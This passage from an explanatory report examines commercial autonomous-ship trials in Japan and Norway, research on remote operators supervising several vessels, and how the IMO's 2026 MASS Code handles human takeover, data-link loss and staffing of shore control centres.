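Other teams use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* applies it to encounters where the autonomous ship gives way and the others keep moving in a straight line. These simplifications are sensible for research, but they leave out the hardest part of Rule 17, which is deciding when to stop relying on a ship that should have given way.

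### Autonomous ships in service

Japan's MEGURI2040, which the Nippon Foundation funds, is the largest programme of commercial trials covered here. It is meant to ease a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents caused by human error. In its first stage, from 2020 to 2022, five groups of companies tested six vessels, according to the shipping company NYK (2026). The second stage put four ships into commercial service.

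The first was the Olympia Dream Seto, a passenger ferry of 942 gross tons. The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026) describes a demonstration on 10 December 2025, when staff in a mobile shore centre supported the ferry. The Genbu, a 135 m container ship, followed on 30 January 2026 on a route between Kobe and Tokyo with three stops, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026). The other two are a cargo ship that vehicles can drive onto, and the Mikage, a 65 m container ship. The Mikage may be the best guide to wider use, because The Nippon Foundation says ships of about its size make up roughly a tenth of Japan's coastal fleet. By 27 March all four had passed a government inspection and begun commercial operation, according to *MEGURI2040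 Second Stage Results Announced* (2026) by Weathernews, one of the participating companies.

The project describes the ships as "Level 4-equivalent". The Nippon Foundation (2025) explains that it borrowed the term from cars because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, was still discussing definitions for ships. As with cars, the label describes only what the ship can do within set limits, not how much of each voyage falls within them or how often a person takes control.

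No intervention rate appears to be public for the four ships in commercial service. To be useful, the rate would need to be reported with the number of encounters with other vessels, because ten unaided trips across an empty bay are weaker evidence than one through busy Tokyo Bay. The foundation wants half of Japan's domestic shipping to be navigated autonomously by 2040, and these figures would help others judge whether that goal is realistic.

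Progress has been slower in Norway, where the battery-powered container ship Yara Birkeland entered service in spring 2022. It takes about an hour to carry fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory to the port of Brevik. Its owner, Yara, planned to move gradually to fully autonomous sailing over the first two years. About 18 months into service, the project manager was still aiming to sail without a crew within another two years (Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*).

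The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. After two years and 175 voyages, Yara said that a crew of three still had to supervise it because of regulatory issues. Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, said the crew was five at the start.

The company has not claimed that software controlled all 175 voyages, and no count of interventions seems to be public here either. Even if software had controlled every voyage and nobody had intervened, the 3/n rule used earlier for track tests would give 95% confidence only that the ship needed help on fewer than 1.7% of voyages. At two and a half voyages a week, that could still mean one intervention every five or six months.

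Norwegian regulators have let people on shore take on more of the supervision of ships. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a project at a remote operations centre, where staff on land can supervise or control ships. The project gained approval for one operator to run one ship in July 2025, and two ships in October. In February 2026 it began a trial with three, the Yara Birkeland and two cargo ships named Marit and Therese.

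The three ships still had crews on their bridges, and the operator said "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The project plans to bring those crew members ashore eventually, so a successful trial with them aboard is limited evidence that one operator could manage three ships without them.

### Supervising ships from shore

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested how well one person can supervise several ships. The 32 participants, some trained navigators and the others video game players, each supervised simulated autonomous ferries from a control room and dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over unprompted.

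The researchers varied five things: the participants' background (navigator or gamer), the number of ferries (one or three), the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), the time spent watching beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), and whether software offered a decision aid. People performed worse with three ferries, with less time to act and without the decision aid. Neither group did better overall. Watching for longer affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance.

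The result for three ferries raises concern about the Norwegian trial, although Veitch's participants had at most a minute to act and a larger ship in open water often allows more time. The finding on boredom may not hold over a working shift, which is much longer than the half hour tested. With about 16 people in each group compared, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The similar results for gamers and navigators do not show that shore centres can do without seafarers, because the test covered two short emergencies and not a night of judging other crews' intentions.

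People have minutes to respond on larger ships, compared with seconds in cars. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 qualified captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, published in September 2025. They treat the ship as if it were autonomous because it sails without the captain's involvement until the call.

| Situation | Time to reach the bridge and understand | Time available |
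|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

On average, captains had about three times as long as they needed, falling to 2.6 times in the most stressful cases. Drivers in the car experiments who had 3 s to respond took 1.14 s, so they also had 2.6 times as long as they needed, although their margin was much smaller in absolute terms.

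As with drivers, some captains respond more slowly than the average suggests. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and a few answers were as high as ten. If a captain received the call when the ships in the crossing example were 12 minutes from collision, a three-minute response would leave about two and a half minutes to begin stopping, and a five-minute response would leave half a minute. A ten-minute response would come two minutes before the collision, too late for the ship to stop.

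These figures rely on the captains' memory, and captains who responded too late may be less willing to answer a survey. The figures also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console would not need to make, but that operator may have nobody to explain the situation. In their most stressful cases, the captains rated the junior officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37, but the bridge's alarms and messages in only 18. When software alerts an operator to step in, the alert should therefore work like a good officer's handover and include the reason, the time left and the actions already tried.

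More time lets an operator compare sensors, call the other ship by radio or ask a colleague. It helps only if someone uses it, which the Royal Majesty's officers did not. University of York researchers ran tests in simulations and in real conditions near the coast, and report that shore staff can detect and diagnose a ship's hazardous deviation from its route in time to respond. This comes from the project's own summary, and a deviation from a known route is easier to spot than a wrong decision to stay on that route when another ship is nearby.

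Shore staff also lose what seafarers call ship sense. An officer on the bridge feels the vibration when the engines change speed, the heel of a turn and the force of the wind. Lynch argues in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators depend more on technology because they lack such physical cues. On shore, Manawanui's officer would have been even less likely to notice that full power astern was making the ship accelerate, unless the screen showed it clearly. Today's shore staff may have spent years at sea, but people who start their careers in a control room will have little ship sense.

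Signal delay is a smaller problem for ships than for cars. In a quarter of a second, the delay on some of Waymo's overseas links, a ship at 15 knots travels 2 m. That hardly matters when deciding whether to turn for a ship four miles away, though it can make remote steering awkward in a tight berth. Limited bandwidth is more serious. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships* lists low bandwidth and high data costs among the obstacles to operating merchant ships from shore. An operator who receives a few blurred images may not be able to tell a fishing boat from a yacht, even if the images arrive quickly. If the link fails completely for five minutes, a ship at that speed covers 1.25 miles with nobody able to correct it.

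Ships that share an operator may also lose time waiting for attention. Suppose each of three ships needs the operator's full attention 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day, independently of the others. Two or more would then need it at once about 0.1% of the time, or roughly ten hours a year. But if each needs attention half the time in coastal fog, at least two will need it at once for half of the time the fog lasts. The San Francisco power cut similarly made Waymo's cars need help at the same time. A ship can slow down in fog while it waits, as Rule 19 often requires, but only to the lowest speed at which it can still steer.

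## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

International safety rules for ships assume that a crew is on board to keep watch, steer and fight fires. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a separate code for ships on which software or people on shore do some of this work. The code requires the people in charge of such a ship to be ready to take over at all times, but it sets no response time and no limit on how many ships one person may supervise.

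The Code defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". Even a ship with a full crew can qualify if software takes over part of the crew's work, such as avoiding collisions, but better automation alone is not enough.

### What the Code covers and when it becomes binding

The Code applies to cargo ships that come under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. It does not cover passenger ships like the Olympia Dream Seto or naval ships like Manawanui. Chapter I generally applies to international voyages, so even a binding version of the Code might not apply to the Genbu or the Yara Birkeland, which sail domestic routes, unless their governments chose to extend it.

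The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. It uses "should" throughout, so its requirements bind a ship only if the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, decides to apply them. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, governments will try out the voluntary Code and report what they learn in an "experience-building phase". The safety committee is due to re-establish a working group at its December 2026 session to plan this phase, and work on the binding text should start in 2028.

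The road map in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) allows the 2032 date to change if the binding text is not mature enough, but the schedule has held so far. IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies, reports that the committee set the 2032 target in December 2024. Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and inspect them, often on behalf of flag states. The association also reports that the drafters settled the chapter on manning and other questions about people in October 2025, four months after finishing many of the other chapters.

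### Always prepared, with ample time

The provisions on human oversight are short, and most of them leave an important question open.

| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| II/8.7.1 | Crew and remote operators can understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions and intervene | Which decisions to verify |
| II/8.7.2 | They should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions | How quickly |
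| II/8.7.3 | A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode and has the means to intervene | What the master can do if the data link fails |
| II/8.7.4 | They have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation and assume responsibility | How many minutes |
| II/10.7 | Software lets them check its behaviour at any time and take over soon enough to minimise risk | How soon that is |
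| III/16.5 | The means of overriding the navigation system is simple, works immediately and is independent of that system | How the person knows when to use it |

An operator could not verify every decision the planning software makes, because a radar that turns once every three seconds sends it 1,200 updates an hour, and it may recalculate the ship's course each time. The operator can realistically check the resulting manoeuvre, such as a 30° turn to starboard, and the Code allows for this by requiring verification only "as appropriate".

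The code requires equipment that allows an immediate override and ample time for a person to use it. The ferry Aratere shows why both matter. Its takeover button sometimes needed a five-second press, so it would not have met the first requirement. Its bypass levers probably would have, but the crew used them too late.

Being always prepared could mean that operators must keep an up-to-date picture of every ship in their charge, in which case one person could hardly supervise more than one ship in traffic. Or it could mean only that operators must be able to form that picture in time, so they can do other work until an alert sounds. The provision on ample time supports this looser reading, because operators who already had the full picture would not need time to form it. But under the looser reading, operators rely on the ship's systems to detect trouble and make it obvious, and the systems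 on the Royal Majesty failed to make it obvious.

Whether the operator has ample time depends on how far the sensors reach. Suppose a 200 m ship travelling at 15 knots detects a small stationary boat 2 nautical miles ahead. If the ship needs 3 km (1.6 nautical miles) to stop, the operator has about a minute and a half to give the order. The captains in Wróbel's survey needed more than three minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. At 10 knots and the same rate of deceleration, the ship needs only 0.7 nautical miles to stop, and the operator has nearly eight minutes. Turning would take less room at either speed. A flag state could therefore ensure ample time with a speed limit, even though the Code gives no figure.

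### The master of an empty ship

Under the Code, the master has the final say on safety, as on a conventional ship, even with nobody on board. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore. Software may draw up a voyage plan, but the master must approve it before the ship can use it. The software must alert the master if conditions require a change to the plan, and the master must be able to receive alerts at all times.

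If crew or other people are on board, the master should be on board too. The three ships in the Norwegian trial still have crews, so under this rule each would need its own master on board. The operator on shore could supervise or steer the ships, but not command them.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid an uncrewed ship from picking up survivors from the water, because it would then have people on board but no master. The drafters can hardly have meant this, since the chapter on search and rescue requires a way for survivors to communicate with the centre on shore.

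Several masters may share responsibility for a voyage, but only one at a time, which allows a centre to work in shifts. The Code does not stop one master from being responsible for several ships.

A master in that position could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The master has to verify each voyage plan before approving it, but someone with five ships may do little more than glance at what the software has produced. If a ship then runs aground because of an error in its plan, the records will show that the master approved the plan. However, the Code requires enough staff for each ship and enough time for a new master to become familiar with it, so the master would have grounds to blame the company.

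### Losing the data link in traffic

The Code applies the term "operational design domain" (ODD) to a single system, as in cars, and uses "operational envelope" for what the whole ship can safely do. A system can therefore leave its ODD while the ship stays within its envelope.

Suppose the westbound ship in the earlier crossing example is an uncrewed container ship with two data links to shore. Its envelope allows up to five other ships within six nautical miles, and requires a working link whenever any ship is that close. (The Code suggests a traffic limit of this form but leaves the number blank.)

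| What happens | State under the Code | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|
| Both links work, with four ships nearby | Normal operation | Continues its voyage |
| The main link fails and the backup takes over | Degraded state | Continues, and alerts the operators that it has no spare link |
| The backup also fails | Fallback state | Carries out a response planned in advance |
| The ship cannot reach or stay in a fallback state | Contingency plan | Follows emergency procedures with help from shore, such as a tug |

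The Code requires the links to keep their full capacity after any single failure, so losing one should make little difference to the operators. If both fail, nobody on shore can tell the ship what to do. This also exposes a gap in the rules on alerts, because the ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state but cannot do so without a link. The operators have to infer the change from the loss of contact, which their control station must show them.

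Designers choose the fallback states, and the flag state has to approve them. A fixed rule to stop whenever the link fails could cause a collision. In the crossing example, the northbound ship manoeuvres to pass behind the westbound ship, which would undo that manoeuvre by slowing down.

A better response would be to hold course and speed until the other ship has passed, then leave the busiest water, slow down and wait. This works only if the ship can avoid collisions without help from shore. Under the Code, designers must assess the risks of each fallback state and show that it does not make the situation worse. If the assessment shows a need, the ship must always have more than one independent fallback state available. It must also be able to anchor by itself, although that helps only in shallow water.

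The master remains responsible throughout for a ship that nobody on shore can control. The provision that people should always be able to take over cannot be met while the link is down. People must therefore exercise their judgement earlier, when they design, test and approve the fallback response. Bainbridge wanted something similar for failures that develop too fast for a person to handle. In the example there are minutes to react, but the operators cannot use them without the link.

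When the link returns, the operators need time to learn what has happened before they take control, because their last picture of the traffic may be many minutes old.

How often both links fail depends mostly on whether the failures have a common cause. Suppose each link is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down for about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from something that disables both, such as a power failure at the centre, the ship is out of contact for more than 50 minutes a year. The rule about single failures does not cover shared causes like this, but the Code also requires the risk assessment to cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

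### Navigation and remote operation

The third part of the Code sets goals for particular functions, such as navigation and remote operation. Each goal has functional requirements, many of which list "expected performances" that a ship can meet to show that it complies. A flag state can agree to waive chapters that do not apply to the ship's design.

The Code requires navigation software to obey the COLREGs. The software must monitor the surroundings continuously, predict how the situation will develop, and change course or speed in a "timely" way. An action to avoid one collision must not create another intolerable risk. If the software fails, there must be another safe way to operate the ship. These requirements leave the vague terms in the COLREGs as hard to program as before, and "timely" is also vague.

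The requirements for remote operation are more specific. Operators must be able to find out:

- whether the link to the ship is working;
- which systems they can control;
- where control is currently being exercised;
- when the ship or the centre has left the operational envelope.

Only one location may have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre must display which one it is. A handover must not leave the ship without control, and a failure at the centre must not put the ship in danger.

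These rules would guard against some kinds of mode confusion, such as staff at two control centres each assuming that the other centre is steering. They would have helped less on Manawanui, where the autopilot and the officer's controls were on the same bridge. A separate provision is more relevant, because it requires navigation software to work with the ship's other systems so that they do not issue conflicting commands, as happened with Manawanui's split control.

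Under the code's chapter on alerts, one situation should, where practicable, produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. This addresses another problem from earlier cases, the unexplained chart alarm on Manawanui. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships must sort them by ship and let the operator pass some ships to a colleague, though this option helps only if a colleague is free.

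### One centre, several ships

The Code allows a remote operations centre to run several ships. For each ship, the centre needs a separate certificate and a separate document setting the minimum staff. It also needs a master plan for watchkeeping across all the ships, which every flag state that issued one of the staffing documents must approve.

The master plan matters because separate staffing documents could count the same person more than once. Suppose three flag states each require one operator on watch, and the company assigns the same person to all three ships. Each document looks satisfactory by itself, but the master plan shows that the centre has one operator for three ships. Any of the three flag states can then refuse to approve the plan.

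Adding a ship can reopen an approval. The Code gives the example of a centre with approval to control one ship, where adding a second may make it necessary to review the original assumptions. This caution is justified, because conflicting demands on an operator grow faster than the number of ships. If each of n ships needs the operator's full attention for a share p of the time, independently of the others, then for small p two or more need it at once for a share of roughly

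p² × n(n − 1)/2.

The last part of the formula is the number of pairs of ships. The table uses the 2% from the earlier example and the exact probabilities.

| Ships per operator | Hours a year when two or more need the operator at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 10 | 142 |

Doubling the number of ships from three to six makes the overlap about five times as long. Fog or a storm would lengthen it further. The Code requires staffing decisions to account for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, so a company should not base its staffing levels on calm days.

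Remote operators must have qualifications at least equal to those that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote work. The video game players in Veitch's experiment would not be eligible without these qualifications. But a flag state may count control-room experience as sea service when operators renew their certificates. An operator who qualified at sea could therefore keep renewing without ever returning there, and gradually lose their ship sense.

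### Readiness without a number

The best defence of the Code is that no single number would suit every ship. A response time of three minutes may be ample in mid-ocean but too slow in a harbour, where a ship can hit a quay in one minute. A limit of two ships per operator might be too strict for ships waiting at anchor and too loose for ships crossing the English Channel in fog. The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 work better because the cars it covers travel on similar roads and within a known range of speeds. The drafters of the Code also wanted to avoid unintended barriers to new technology, and a number chosen in 2026 would have had little evidence to support it.

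Classification societies have supported this gradual approach. Kei (2026), a vice president of the American classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry has moved from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. He describes autonomy as something that "still relies on human involvement, whether onboard or ashore", and thinks regulators have a responsibility to provide strong oversight.

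Some flag states have worked closely with the classification societies. IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted jointly with Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom three months before the Code's adoption, proposed small editorial changes to make the draft consistent. This may mean the main disputes were over by then, though a consistency check would have been unlikely to reopen them anyway.

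Because the Code leaves out the numbers, somebody else has to choose them, and may do so badly or in private. A flag state can issue the certificates itself or let an organisation it recognises, often a classification society, do so. Shipowners can choose where to register their ships, and they normally pay the society that inspects them. One flag state might allow six ships per operator and another only two, and both could claim to follow the Code. The Code's footnotes refer to the societies' detailed rules on computer systems and cyber security, but those subjects do not cover how many ships a tired operator can follow at night.

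Masters and operators are most at risk from the lack of an agreed response time. A company can write "always prepared" into its procedures without hiring anyone, and if an operator then takes five minutes to respond, an investigator may conclude that the operator was not prepared. Some captains in Wróbel's survey said they needed that long. An agreed response time would protect operators, because a company that gave them less time would clearly be at fault.

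The Code does offer a benchmark, the level of safety people expect of a conventional ship. A conventional ship under way has an officer on watch for that ship alone. A company that wants one operator to watch three ships should therefore have to show that the operator, helped by the software, does at least as well as three officers would. Veitch's results with three ferries give reason to doubt that one operator can do this.

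Goal-based rules can stay flexible even if individual ships have fixed numerical limits. A flag state could require each company to state the longest response time its safety argument allows, and to test whether ordinary operators can meet it with all their ships running and several in trouble. The Code already provides for most of this. Companies must describe how they divide tasks between people and software, in enough detail for the flag state to judge the operators' workload. Remote operators must take part in testing the system under realistic conditions. A provisional certificate can limit a ship to a particular area and period while the tests continue.

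The experience-building phase could then show which numbers work. The road map includes a common template for collecting data, but governments have yet to agree on it. If the template leaves out response times and the number of ships per operator, those who start drafting the binding code in 2028 will have little more evidence for a limit than the drafters had in 2026. Near misses would be especially informative, but ships have to keep detailed logs for only 30 days, so a near miss that nobody reports within a month may leave no record.
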